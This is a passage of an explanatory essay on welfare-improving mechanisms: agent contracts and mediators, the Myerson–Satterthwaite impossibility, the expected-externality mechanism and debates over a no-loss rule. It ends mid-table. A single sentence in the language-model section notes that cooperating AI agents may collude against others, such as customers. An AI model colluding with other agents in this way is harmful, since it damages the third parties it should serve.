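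Christoffersen and colleagues contrast this with agreements that only bind agents to certain actions. In the river-cleaning game, no selfish agent would sign up to clean while the others eat apples. With payments, an apple-eater can offer a fee for each piece of waste removed. In another of their games, slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 for every unit of time it is delayed, while each car loses only 1. Maximizing total welfare requires the cars to give up some progress, so without payments it isn't a Pareto improvement. Under a contract, the ambulance can pay them for the delay.

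Agents provably always reach the highest total if contracts can specify large enough transfers for every situation and combination of actions. This result holds when each agent acts in its own interest at every stage and only one agent can propose contracts. That agent offers the others just enough to match what they would get without a contract, so no agent loses, but only the proposer gains, keeping the whole surplus. If two or more agents can propose contracts, the total may fall short of the maximum. Limiting the size of transfers to make the result fairer may also lower the total.

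Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts produced the highest possible total for all three group sizes. In the more complex games, agents at first struggled to learn which contracts to propose. The researchers then had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts, to learn what each was worth, before learning to propose and accept them. With this method, contracts almost always did at least as well as a single controller choosing everyone's actions. The exception among the complex games was two agents gathering apples on a large grid, where they rarely got in each other's way and did best when trained separately. The published results are group totals, so they don't show directly whether any agent lost.

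*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) discusses agents who make binding promises of payment before they play. It cites Jackson and Wilkie's finding that when every player can make such promises, players may use them strategically to influence what the others do. Unilateral promises don't secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so later designs require the other players to consent to a contract before it takes effect.

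### Mediators that agents are willing to use

A mediator changes the agents' actions instead of their payoffs. It acts for any agent that agrees, while the others act for themselves. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, designed one that aims to improve outcomes for the agents that delegate to it without making any of them worse off. When its model of their utilities was wrong, performance declined gradually to the level without a mediator, because the agents remained free to act for themselves.

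Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents and found that a mediator which maximises only its members' total reward may not attract everyone. Suppose three agents each have 1 unit to contribute to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all three. If all contribute, each gains 1. If the mediator contributes for any two agents that join, those two gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3 by staying out, so the third doesn't join.

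Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints. An agent that joins must expect at least as much as it would get outside, and an agent that stays out must not expect more than it would get by joining. In the example, the mediator can satisfy both by contributing only 75% of the time when two agents have joined. This lowers the outsider's expected gain to 1, so the outsider no longer benefits from staying out.

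| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without the constraints | Mediator with the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The figures are average rewards, where 1 is the maximum. With three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time when two had joined, close to the theoretical 75%.

The length of the commitment also affects the result. In a version with three agents and ten rounds, the constrained mediator achieved 0.48 when agents could leave after any round and 0.99 when they joined for all ten. Checking every round lowers the result here, as it does under the stepwise no-loss rule.

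Ivanov and colleagues also study a game where the highest total requires one agent to sacrifice its payoff and no payment is possible. If Ada and Ben both defect, each gets 1. If both cooperate, each gets 2. Ben can also sacrifice his payoff, which gives Ada 5 and him 0. A mediator that always chose the sacrifice would achieve the highest total, but Ben would refuse to use it. The best mediator he will accept chooses the sacrifice half the time and mutual cooperation the other half. Ada then expects 3.5 and Ben expects 1, for a total of 4.5. The trained mediator reached a total of about 4.35.

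Ben is protected only ex ante here, since he gets 0 instead of 1 whenever the mediator chooses the sacrifice. If Ada could pay him, they could choose the sacrifice every time. A payment of 2 would leave Ada with 3 and Ben with 2, so both would do better than by defecting, and the total would be 5.

### Contracts and mediators with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on language models from 2024 and 2025. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. Each model proposed a contract or a strategy for the mediator, and the players voted on the proposals. Each player then decided whether to accept the winning contract or use the winning mediator.

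In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures are averages over all the games and opponents.

| Model | Neither | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
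| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Every model did better on average with either method than without one, although a model could still have lost in particular games. Contracts produced the higher total but divided it less equally. Both versions of Gemini received more than they would have if everyone had cooperated without payments. Claude's average under contracts is uncertain (±0.29), and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice".

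In a simulated population where higher-scoring models became more common, the average rose to almost exactly 1 with contracts or mediators but fell to 0.02 with neither.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every agent prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, rational agents can sustain that outcome with either method. Neither method guarantees cooperation, though, because universal defection remains an equilibrium. The researchers also warn that cooperating agents may be colluding against everyone else, as the four firms might be against their customers.

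### Minimum utilities without payments

Some benefits can't be transferred. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which would be worth less to anyone else. When agents can't compensate one another, a designer can still look for the highest total among the outcomes that give each agent a minimum utility. Setting that minimum at each agent's baseline gives the no-loss condition.

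In the example from Yan and colleagues, Ada and Ben can't use (4, 2) without payments, because Ben would drop from −16 to −20. By arithmetic, the best outcome that leaves neither below their baseline is about (3.11, 1.78), where Ada gets 7.11, Ben gets −16 and the total is −8.89. That total is only 0.89 lower than with payments, but all the gain now goes to Ada. This point isn't an equilibrium either, so something must enforce it.

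Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, give a procedure for finding such outcomes when each agent can observe only its own utility. The agents begin by acting at random. After each round, every agent broadcasts either 1 or 0. It always sends 0 if its utility is no higher than its minimum. Otherwise it sends 1 with probability

ε^(1 − wᵢuᵢ),

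where wᵢ is the agent's weight in the total and ε is a small number between 0 and 1. A more satisfied agent is therefore more likely to send 1. The probability that all n agents send 1 is ε^(n − W), where W is the weighted total, provided that every agent is above its minimum.

Suppose there are two agents with weights of 1 and minimums of 0.2, and ε is 0.01.

| Utilities | Total | Chance that both send 1 |
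|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.15 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The first outcome has the highest total but never wins unanimous approval, because it leaves one agent below its minimum. The second wins approval about six times as often as the third. After enough rounds, each agent settles on the action it took most often when all agents sent 1.

Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from the best permitted total, summed over all rounds, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The result requires a single best outcome, weighted utilities below 1 and a small enough ε. If two outcomes tie for best, the agents may choose actions from different ones and end up with a much worse combination. A smaller ε separates good outcomes from bad ones more sharply, but it makes unanimous approval rarer and the agents have to explore for longer.

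The minimums apply only to the outcome the agents settle on. While the agents are acting at random, any of them can fall below its minimum. The procedure also relies on agents to follow it faithfully, but an agent could steer the group towards an outcome it prefers by sending 0 whenever it dislikes the current one.

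## When private information makes the no-loss condition unattainable

Yan and colleagues' regulator can compensate every loser because it knows what each agent gains or loses. Often only the agents know these amounts, so anyone due compensation has a reason to overstate their loss, and anyone who must pay it has a reason to understate their gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this can block worthwhile changes even with only one seller and one buyer.

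### A seller and a buyer with private values

Suppose Ada owns a bicycle that is worth s to her and b to Ben, in hundreds of pounds, and each knows only their own value. If b is higher than s, a sale creates a gain of b − s, and any price between s and b leaves both better off than no sale.

One plan is to ask both for their values and set the price halfway between. If Ada's value is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.8, honest answers give a price of 0.55, and each gains 0.25. If Ada claims 0.6 instead, the price rises to 0.7 and she gains 0.4. But if Ben's value had been 0.5, her claim would have prevented a sale with a total gain of 0.2. Ben has a similar reason to understate his value.

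Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out what prices the two would name if each value were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, Ada asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and Ben offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If s is 0.3 and b is 0.8, she asks for 0.45, he offers about 0.62, and they trade at about 0.53. If b is instead 0.5, he offers only about 0.42, which is less than she asks, so they don't trade. They trade only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

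### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A designer might hope to rescue the lost sales with a better procedure. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure can have all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and never when the seller does.
- Truthfulness: each trader does best on average by being honest, if the other is honest too.
- Budget balance: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
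- Participation: each trader, knowing their own value but not the other's, expects to do at least as well as with no trade.

This participation constraint is the interim version of the no-loss condition, which falls between the ex ante and ex post versions.

The theorem requires truthful reports, but it still covers every bargaining game that the traders are free to refuse. If the traders would exaggerate in some game, an organiser could ask for their true values and make the same exaggerations for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither trader would have a reason to lie to the organiser. Economists call this the revelation principle.

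The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere within some range, and that the ranges overlap. If Ada's value were never above 0.4 and Ben's never below 0.6, a price of 0.5 would always work. A fixed price can also work if the ranges have gaps. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. But if there is even a small chance of every value in between, no procedure has all four properties.

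The impossibility result also assumes that traders care only about their average gain and that money is worth the same to them however much they have. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption about money and suppose instead that people value the item more as they get richer. They find that efficient trade is then possible if the traders' utilities don't respond too strongly to their private information.

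### Why honesty costs more than trade produces

The proof uses the minimum gain that traders need in order to report their values honestly. If Ben's value is b, he could report a slightly lower value, b − δ. He would then get the bicycle as often as a buyer whose value really was b − δ, and pay as much, but the bicycle would be worth δ more to him each time he got it. To keep him honest, the scheme must therefore give him an expected gain that exceeds the lower-value buyer's by at least δ times that buyer's chance of getting the bicycle.

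Adding up these small steps from 0 to b gives Ben's minimum gain. When both values are uniform on 0 to 1 and trade is efficient, a buyer with value t gets the bicycle with probability t, because that is the chance that Ada's value is lower. Ben must therefore expect at least

∫₀ᵇ t dt = b²/2.

By the same reasoning, Ada must expect at least (1 − s)²/2. Each of these amounts averages 1/6, so together the traders need an average of 1/3. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, so someone else must supply the other 1/6.

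The Groves payments described earlier need exactly this subsidy. Ben pays Ada's reported value, s, and Ada receives Ben's reported value, b. Each gains the whole of b − s and has no reason to lie, but the organiser loses b − s on every sale.

For other distributions, the smallest subsidy is

∫ F_S(t)·[1 − F_B(t)] dt,

where F_S(t) is the chance that the seller's value is below t, 1 − F_B(t) is the chance that the buyer's is above t, and the integral covers the values that both traders could have. It is positive whenever the ranges overlap. If the two ranges are the same, it equals the average gain from efficient trade, so the subsidy must be as large as everything that trade creates.

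### The best scheme without a subsidy

Myerson and Satterthwaite also look for the scheme that creates the highest average gain without a subsidy. With uniform values, they show that b − s must average at least 1/2 across the sales that take place. Under efficient trade it averages only 1/3, so the scheme has to leave out the sales that gain the least. Leaving out every sale worth less than 1/4 brings the average to exactly 1/2. The total gain is then

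∫ d(1 − d) dd from d = 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64,

where d is the gap between the values and 1 − d is its probability density.

| Rule for trade | Chance of a sale | Average gain created | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever b exceeds s | 50% | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | organiser pays 1/6 |
| When b exceeds s by at least 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | none |
| At a fixed price of 1/2, if both accept | 25% | 1/8 = 0.125 | none |
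| When b exceeds s by at least 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | broker takes 1/24 |

The best scheme without a subsidy loses 44% of worthwhile sales but only 16% of the gain, because the sales it loses are the least valuable. Chatterjee and Samuelson's halfway-price game produces the same sales as this scheme, so no other voluntary game without a subsidy can produce a larger average gain. If the traders can deal only through a profit-maximizing broker (last row), the broker blocks three-quarters of worthwhile sales and keeps half of the gain from the rest.

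### How much the participation constraint costs

If traders could be required to take part, an honest and balanced scheme could achieve efficient trade. The welfare lost under a voluntary scheme is therefore the effect of adding the participation constraint to the other requirements. Several papers from 2026 calculate how large this loss can be.

*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best voluntary scheme without a subsidy achieves at least half of the gain from efficient trade, whatever the distributions of the two values. No higher guarantee is possible, because for some distributions the best scheme achieves only slightly more than half. Before this proof, researchers knew only that the worst-case share lay between about 32% and 74%. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee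 to markets with many buyers and sellers, where each buyer wants one item and each seller has one.

The worst cases arise only with unusual distributions of values. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) raises the guarantee to about 72% if buyers' values have a monotone hazard rate. This means that, among buyers who value the item at v or more, the concentration of values close to v never falls as v rises. The uniform distribution has this property.

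The lost welfare also looks smaller as a share of the total, which includes what the item is worth to a seller who keeps it. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*, calculate that the best voluntary scheme always achieves at least 88.8% of the highest possible total, or 91.1% if buyers' values have a monotone hazard rate.

A stricter standard of honesty limits the possible schemes further. If honesty must be each trader's best choice whatever the other reports, and the seller must receive everything the buyer pays, the only possible schemes are a fixed price or a price drawn at random without regard to the reports.

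| When honesty must be best | Gain, worst case | Gain, uniform values | Total welfare, worst case | Total welfare, uniform values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 50% | 84% | 88.8% | 96% |
| Whatever the other reports (fixed price) | no guaranteed share | 75% | 73.8% | 94% |

Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, examine whether letting the organiser destroy part of the buyer's payment can make the traders better off. Destroying money is always wasteful when honesty need only be best on average. When honesty must be best whatever the other trader reports, it can greatly increase both traders' gains for some distributions of their values, provided that the scheme also uses chance to decide whether they trade. Even these schemes cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gain from efficient trade.

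### A public good that needs everyone's consent

With many agents, almost the whole gain can be lost. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, when each agent privately knows what a yes is worth to them. They prove that, if these values are independent and some mild conditions hold, the chance of an efficient yes approaches zero as the number of agents grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

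The reason is that each person's report becomes less likely to decide the outcome as the population grows. Suppose a flood barrier would cost £150 per resident, and each resident is equally likely to value it at £100 or £300. The average value is £200, so in a large town the barrier is almost certainly worth building. Let P be the chance that it is built, and let δ be the increase in that chance when a resident reports £300 instead of £100.

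A resident who values the barrier at £100 will pay, on average, no more than £100 times the chance of getting it. One who values it at £300 could report £100 and pay the same. Doing so would reduce the chance of getting the barrier by only δ, so this resident will pay at most £300·δ extra for being honest. Averaging over both kinds of resident, the most the town can collect per head is

£100·P + £100·δ.

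The expected cost is £150·P per head. The town can cover it only if P is no more than 2δ.

No decision rule can make δ large for the average resident of a big town. With two equally likely values, a simple majority vote gives the highest possible average δ, which is about 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of residents.

| Residents | Highest average δ | Highest chance that the barrier goes ahead |
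|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.16% |

A compulsory tax solves the problem. The town could ask residents for their values, build the barrier if at least a quarter report £300, and charge everyone £150. Residents who value it at £300 want it built and those who value it at £100 don't, so both groups have a reason to report honestly. The budget balances, and the town builds the barrier whenever it is worth building. The average gain is £50 per resident, but about half the residents lose £50 each while the others gain £150 each. The no-loss condition would spare the first group this loss by preventing the project.

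The problem is less severe for goods such as a private park, where the owner can turn away people who don't pay. A resident who claims a low value then risks losing access to the park even if it opens.

### Paying agents for their expected effect on others

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published what is now called the expected-externality mechanism, which is efficient, truthful and balanced but doesn't satisfy the participation constraint. Its payments depend on how an agent's report would affect the others on average, whereas Groves payments depend on what the others actually report.

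Let eᵢ(rᵢ) be the total value that the other agents can expect from the decision if agent i reports rᵢ and they report honestly. Agent i receives this amount and pays an equal share of what each of the others receives:

tᵢ = eᵢ(rᵢ) − [1/(n − 1)]·Σⱼ≠ᵢ eⱼ(rⱼ).

The other n − 1 agents together fund each agent's eᵢ, so the payments sum to zero. As with Groves payments, each agent's payoff is a difference reward, but only on average, so an agent does best by being honest if the others are honest too. To calculate the payments, the organiser must know how likely the agents' possible values are.

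In the bicycle example, Ben's report of b takes the bicycle from Ada whenever her value is lower, which costs her b²/2 on average. Ada's report of s gives Ben the bicycle whenever his value is higher, which is worth (1 − s²)/2 to him on average. Ben therefore pays Ada the sum of these two amounts. If she also makes a fixed payment of 1/4 to Ben, to treat the two sides equally, his net payment is

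1/4 + (b² − s²)/2,

whether or not the bicycle changes hands.

Ben then expects a gain of b²/2 − 1/12 and Ada expects (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12. Ben would rather not take part if his value is below about 0.41, and Ada would rather not if hers is above about 0.59. The chance that at least one of them expects to lose is 65%. If Ben's value is 0, he never gets the bicycle but pays 1/12 on average. A larger fixed payment to Ben would remove his expected loss but increase Ada's.

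### Agreeing before anyone knows their value

Before they learn their values, Ada and Ben each expect to gain 1/12 from this mechanism, so both would agree to it. The contract must be binding, because if Ben later finds that the bicycle is worth only 0.2 to him, he will expect to lose about 0.06 and will withdraw if he can.

| When a trader can refuse | Highest average gain, uniform values |
|---|---|
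| Before learning their own value | 1/6 |
| After learning their own value | 9/64 |
| After seeing the outcome | 9/64 |

With uniform values, the loss in total welfare comes entirely from letting traders refuse once they know their own values. Also letting them refuse after seeing the outcome does not add to this loss. In the halfway-price game, whenever the two trade, Ada has asked for at least her value and Ben has offered no more than his, so neither loses from the sale.

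Early agreement suits people who can foresee a decision before they know how it will affect them, such as business partners drafting terms for a future split. It doesn't help the residents who already know that the flood barrier is worth only £100 to them.

### Dividing ownership

Changing who owns the item can also make efficient trade possible. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, consider partners who each own a share of something that only one of them can keep, such as a business or a family farm. The partners' values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution. Each partner's baseline is the value of their share.

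If the partners have equal shares, some efficient, truthful and balanced scheme always satisfies the interim participation constraint. If one partner owns everything, no such scheme exists, even with many potential buyers.

Divided ownership helps because partners don't know whether they will buy or sell. A partner who exaggerates gets a better price when selling but pays more when buying. Partners who expect to buy about as much as they sell have no reason to misreport, and they gain the least from taking part.

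Suppose Ada and Ben each own half of the bicycle, and their values for it are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In Cramton and colleagues' bidding game, the higher bidder gets the whole bicycle and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, each bids half the square of their value. If Ada's value is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.8, she bids 0.045, he bids 0.32, and he pays her 0.275. She gives up a half-share worth 0.15 to her, and he gains one worth 0.4 to him, so each ends up 0.125 better off. A partner with a value of 1/2 has the lowest expected gain, which is still 1/24.

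The guarantee doesn't hold ex post. If Ada's value is 0.50 and Ben's is 0.52, he pays her only about 0.01 for a half-share worth 0.25 to her.

A partnership can be dissolved efficiently even when shares are unequal. With two partners and uniform values, this is possible as long as neither owns more than 79%, though a partner with more than half needs an extra payment before the bidding. With 200 partners, the largest share can be up to 88%.

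These results conflict with the usual form of the Coase theorem, which holds that people will reach an efficient outcome whoever owns the asset, if bargaining is free of other obstacles. When values are private, the initial division of ownership affects whether they can reach one. Cramton and colleagues apply this to the US Federal Communications Commission's plan to award mobile-telephone licences by lottery. A lottery creates a single owner, who can't be relied on to resell efficiently. The applicants would do better to pool their equal chances before the lottery and play the bidding game for the licence.

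### Larger markets and outside money

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists proofs that trade becomes almost efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, which is the opposite of the tendency with public goods. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite for uniformly distributed values. With six traders on each side who each deal in one item, trade achieves 99.31% of the possible gain. If traders may hold several units, two on each side can be enough for full efficiency.

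In both settings, one person's report has less effect as the number of participants grows. A seller in a large market can hardly move the price by exaggerating but may still miss a sale. A resident who understates the value of a flood barrier, however, may pay less and will almost certainly get the same barrier as everyone else.

An outside subsidy can restore efficiency even with only two traders, but someone has to pay for it. In the bicycle example, taxpayers would spend 0.167 on average to increase the gain from trade by only 0.026 over the best unsubsidised scheme. Most of the money would go to Ada and Ben. If Ada and Ben instead each paid a fee of 1/12 before learning their values, the fees would cover the subsidy, and their expected gains would be the same as under the expected-externality mechanism.

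Smaller subsidies can achieve more per dollar. Bei and colleagues calculate that a subsidy equal to 1% of the gain from efficient trade raises the guaranteed share of that gain from 50% to at least 56.6%, and a 10% subsidy raises it to about 73.5%. Guaranteeing efficient trade for every distribution requires a subsidy as large as the whole gain.

The table shows which properties each scheme gives up. Participation means the interim version unless the table states otherwise.

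| Scheme | Efficiency | Truthfulness | Budget balance | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway price between the two claims | given up | given up | kept | kept |
| Truthful version of the halfway-price game | given up | kept on average | kept | kept |
| Fixed price | given up | kept | kept | kept |
| Groves payments with an outside subsidy | kept | kept | given up | kept |
| Compulsory tax for the flood barrier | kept | kept | kept | given up |
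| Expected-externality mechanism | kept | kept on average | kept | kept only before agents learn their values |
| Truthful version of the equal partners' bidding game | kept | kept on average | kept | kept, with shared ownership as the baseline |

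## Should every change have to leave no one worse off?

The town could build a worthwhile flood barrier with a compulsory tax, but a rule that no one may lose would stop the project. Some arguments for such a rule are moral, and others are practical, such as that agents who lose may leave or that designers may misjudge what is good for them. Critics reply that the rule protects unjust advantages and blocks too many worthwhile changes.

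### Agents who can leave

An agent that does worse inside a scheme than outside it will leave if it can, and the others then lose its contribution. A scheme that would raise total welfare if everyone stayed may therefore lower it if some leave. Yan and colleagues add that losses can make agents less willing to cooperate with a regulator.

Suppose three firms share a delivery network and each earns 10. A reform would change their earnings to 18, 14 and 6, raising the total from 30 to 38. But the third firm can earn 8 on its own, so it leaves. Without its vans, the other two earn 11 and 9. The total, including the third firm's 8, falls to 28.

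This argument supports guaranteeing each agent only as much as it could get by leaving, which may be less than it had before the change. The third firm will stay if it gets 8, so the others need to pay it only 2, and it ends up 2 below its original 10. Someone who can't sell a house beside a new airport can't threaten to leave, so the argument gives the authorities no reason to compensate her.

### Gains and losses that may not be comparable

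If no fact determines how Ada's units of utility compare with Ben's, a claimed rise in W may reflect only the observer's choice of weights. A change of (+3, −1) lowers the total if one of Ben's units counts as much as four of Ada's. A change that helps someone and hurts no one avoids this problem, because it raises the total under any positive weights. Any change that hurts someone lowers the total if that person's loss is given enough weight.

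The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), agrees that calling an uncompensated change an improvement requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. But he concludes that people should make such comparisons openly, and he does not propose rejecting every change that needs one.

The argument also doesn't justify a rule that always keeps the status quo. Such a rule treats the status quo as better than the change, but if nobody can compare Ada's gain with Ben's loss, nobody can show which is better.

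Rough comparisons of people's welfare may be enough for many decisions, as Amartya Sen argued in 1970. Suppose people disagree about how to weigh Ada's units against Ben's but agree that neither counts more than four times as much as the other. A change of (+5, −1) then raises the total under every weighting they accept, because Ben's loss counts as at most 4 of Ada's units, but they may still disagree about a change of (+3, −1).

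### When the designer has the wrong total

Even if utilities are comparable, a designer may leave something out of W or weight it wrongly. Suppose a council plans to redesign a street and adds up the effects on drivers, cyclists and shopkeepers, who would gain 2, 2 and 1. It forgets bus passengers, who would lose 9. Its measure of W would rise by 5, while the true total would fall by 4. A rule that nobody may lose would stop the project, but only if someone asked the bus passengers how it would affect them.

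If the council checks for losses only among the three groups it has already counted, the project passes both tests. In Yan and colleagues' simulation of four competing firms, the mechanism also protected only those it counted: the firms kept their profits while their customers paid higher prices. The no-loss condition therefore helps with an incomplete W only when the designer also checks for losses among people W leaves out.

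The requirement that no one lose is more useful when the designer has counted everyone but given them the wrong weights, because a change without losers also raises the total under the correct weights, whatever they are.

Suppose a designer measuring the gains of ten agents may overestimate each one by up to 1. If the measured total doesn't fall, the true total can fall by at most 10. Requiring that no agent's measured gain be negative leaves this limit at 10, but ensures that no agent truly loses more than 1. Without the requirement, one agent could lose 1,000 if the others appeared to gain 1,000 in total.

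The rule that provides this protection also blocks some changes that W correctly rates as improvements. A designer has more reason to adopt the rule when W is untested or the losses would be irreversible than when W has a long record of success.

### Whether one person's gain can cancel another's loss

Someone who has a bad tooth removed accepts pain now for greater comfort later. The comfort makes up for the pain because the same person gets both. But when Ada gains 3 and Ben loses 1, nobody experiences a net gain of 2. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism takes a way of choosing that makes sense for one person and applies it to a whole society. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that society consists of separate people, each with one life, and is not a being that can make sacrifices for its own later good.

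If they are right, Ben is entitled to a better justification than the size of the total. But some other justification might be good enough, and neither philosopher held that nobody may ever lose. Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities in a society's basic institutions only if they benefit its worst-off members. If we apply that idea to the earlier choice between (9, 1) and (8, 8), it favours (8, 8), even though Ada loses 1. Nozick objected to violations of people's rights, and losing customers to a better shop doesn't violate a shopkeeper's rights.

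A utilitarian can add that people who miss out on gains are separate persons too. If a no-loss rule keeps Ada at 9, Ben stays at 1 instead of rising to 8, and nothing Ada keeps compensates him for the 7 he misses. The rule counts her loss but not his missed gain because it measures both from the status quo. Its defenders therefore need a reason to think the status quo is a fair starting point.

### Protecting an unjust baseline

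A change should often be allowed even if it leaves someone worse off. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it provided £20 million to compensate slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. If losses are measured from each person's position before abolition, the no-loss condition requires compensating the owners, but requires only that the enslaved people be no worse off than they were in slavery.

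A defender of the condition can choose a baseline other than the status quo. Suppose Ada and Ben are at (9, 1) and the baseline is an equal division of their total, 5 each. The move to (8, 8) now passes, because both end up above 5. The move to (10, 2), which passes when the baseline is the status quo, now fails because Ben is still below 5. But the designer must first decide that Ada and Ben are entitled to equal shares, which doesn't follow from the no-loss condition.

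The status quo can matter even if it is unjust, because people plan around it. When a farm subsidy is abolished, a farmer who recently borrowed to buy land at a price inflated by the subsidy loses more than one who inherited the land and has received the subsidy for decades. This is a reason to phase the subsidy out or pay temporary compensation, but not to keep it forever.

### Vetoes and hold-outs

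A regulator who knows everyone's payoffs can check whether anyone loses without asking for their consent. When only the agents know what they stand to lose, the obvious test is whether they consent, which gives each of them a veto. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed a similar rule for public spending. Legislators would vote on each project together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve it only if they were nearly unanimous. If a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost leaves everyone better off, so failing to find one would suggest that the project isn't worthwhile.

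People may refuse a change that wouldn't hurt them. Calabresi points out that someone may object because agreeing would give up a "bargaining chip", a claim to part of the gains. Suppose a railway company needs ten plots, each worth £100,000 to its owner, and the line is worth £1.5 million to the company. That leaves a surplus of £500,000 to share. If each owner holds out for £160,000, the total is £1.6 million and the company abandons the line, even though any price between £100,000 and £150,000 per plot would have left everyone better off.

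In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two costs of group decisions. When a rule requires more people to agree, a decision is less likely to harm those who oppose it, but reaching agreement takes more time and bargaining. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. The figures below are invented to show how the two costs might compare.

| Share who must agree | Expected harm to opponents | Cost of reaching agreement | Sum |
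|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Three-quarters | 25 | 33 | 58 |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Everyone | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Here the best rule requires three-quarters to agree. Buchanan and Tullock still favored unanimity for choosing the constitution. They argued that people who don't yet know which side of future disputes they will be on could all agree to a constitution that lets smaller majorities settle those disputes. Everyone would then have consented to the voting rule, though not to each decision made under it.

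Compulsory purchase compensates owners without letting them veto the sale. If the state makes every owner sell for £130,000, each gains £30,000 and the railway keeps £200,000. In 1972 Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called this a liability rule, under which someone may take property by paying a price that an outside authority sets. Owners avoid a loss only if that price is at least what the property is worth to them. At £130,000, someone who would sell a family home only for £180,000 or more loses £50,000.

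### Whether any change could pass

Calabresi's main objection is that the no-loss condition leaves nothing for a reformer to recommend. His argument has four steps:

1. If a change would help someone and hurt no one, nobody has a reason to object.
2. People would already have made any such change that they knew about and were able to make.
3. The costs of bargaining, finding information and compensating losers limit what people can do, just as friction limits what an engine can do.
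4. Any change that people haven't yet made is therefore unknown to them, beyond their current ability, or harmful to someone.

He applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. The two accomplices would both gain from an organisation that enforced silence. If no such organisation exists, either creating one would cost too much or it would hurt somebody else, in this case the jailer.

The third step makes the conclusion true almost by definition, because it counts every obstacle to agreement as a limit on what is currently possible. Calabresi accepts that discoveries can make everyone better off and that it may be worth paying people to look for them. Hall's proposal to toll only half the lanes of a highway is an attempt at such a discovery. Even if nobody could have made the change before Hall described it, a city can still use the no-loss condition to help choose between his plan and a toll on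 every lane.

Calabresi's broad definition of a loss is harder to answer. He counts people as worse off if they envy the winners or believe that the winners don't deserve their gains. Hall's model includes only travel time and money. If one driver resents tolls on principle, the plan leaves that driver worse off in Calabresi's sense. A city can ignore the resentment, but Calabresi replies that it is then judging whose losses matter. Counting every kind of loss would block nearly every change, but leaving some out requires the kind of value judgements the rule was meant to avoid.

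### The argument that everyone gains in the long run

Some economists have argued that a society can accept individual losses and still leave almost everyone better off over time. In 1938 Harold Hotelling suggested that if a government built many public works whose benefits exceeded their costs, most people in every part of the country would probably be better off. Hicks made a similar claim in 1941 about consistently making efficient changes. Polinsky's *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria* (1972) set out a general probabilistic framework for such arguments and a "quasi-Paretian criterion".

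Suppose each change gives an agent +3 or −1 with equal chance, independently of its earlier results. About half the agents lose from the first change. But an agent is worse off than it started after 25 changes only if it gained from six or fewer of them, which is unlikely.

| Number of changes | Average gain per agent | Share of agents who are behind |
|---|---|---|
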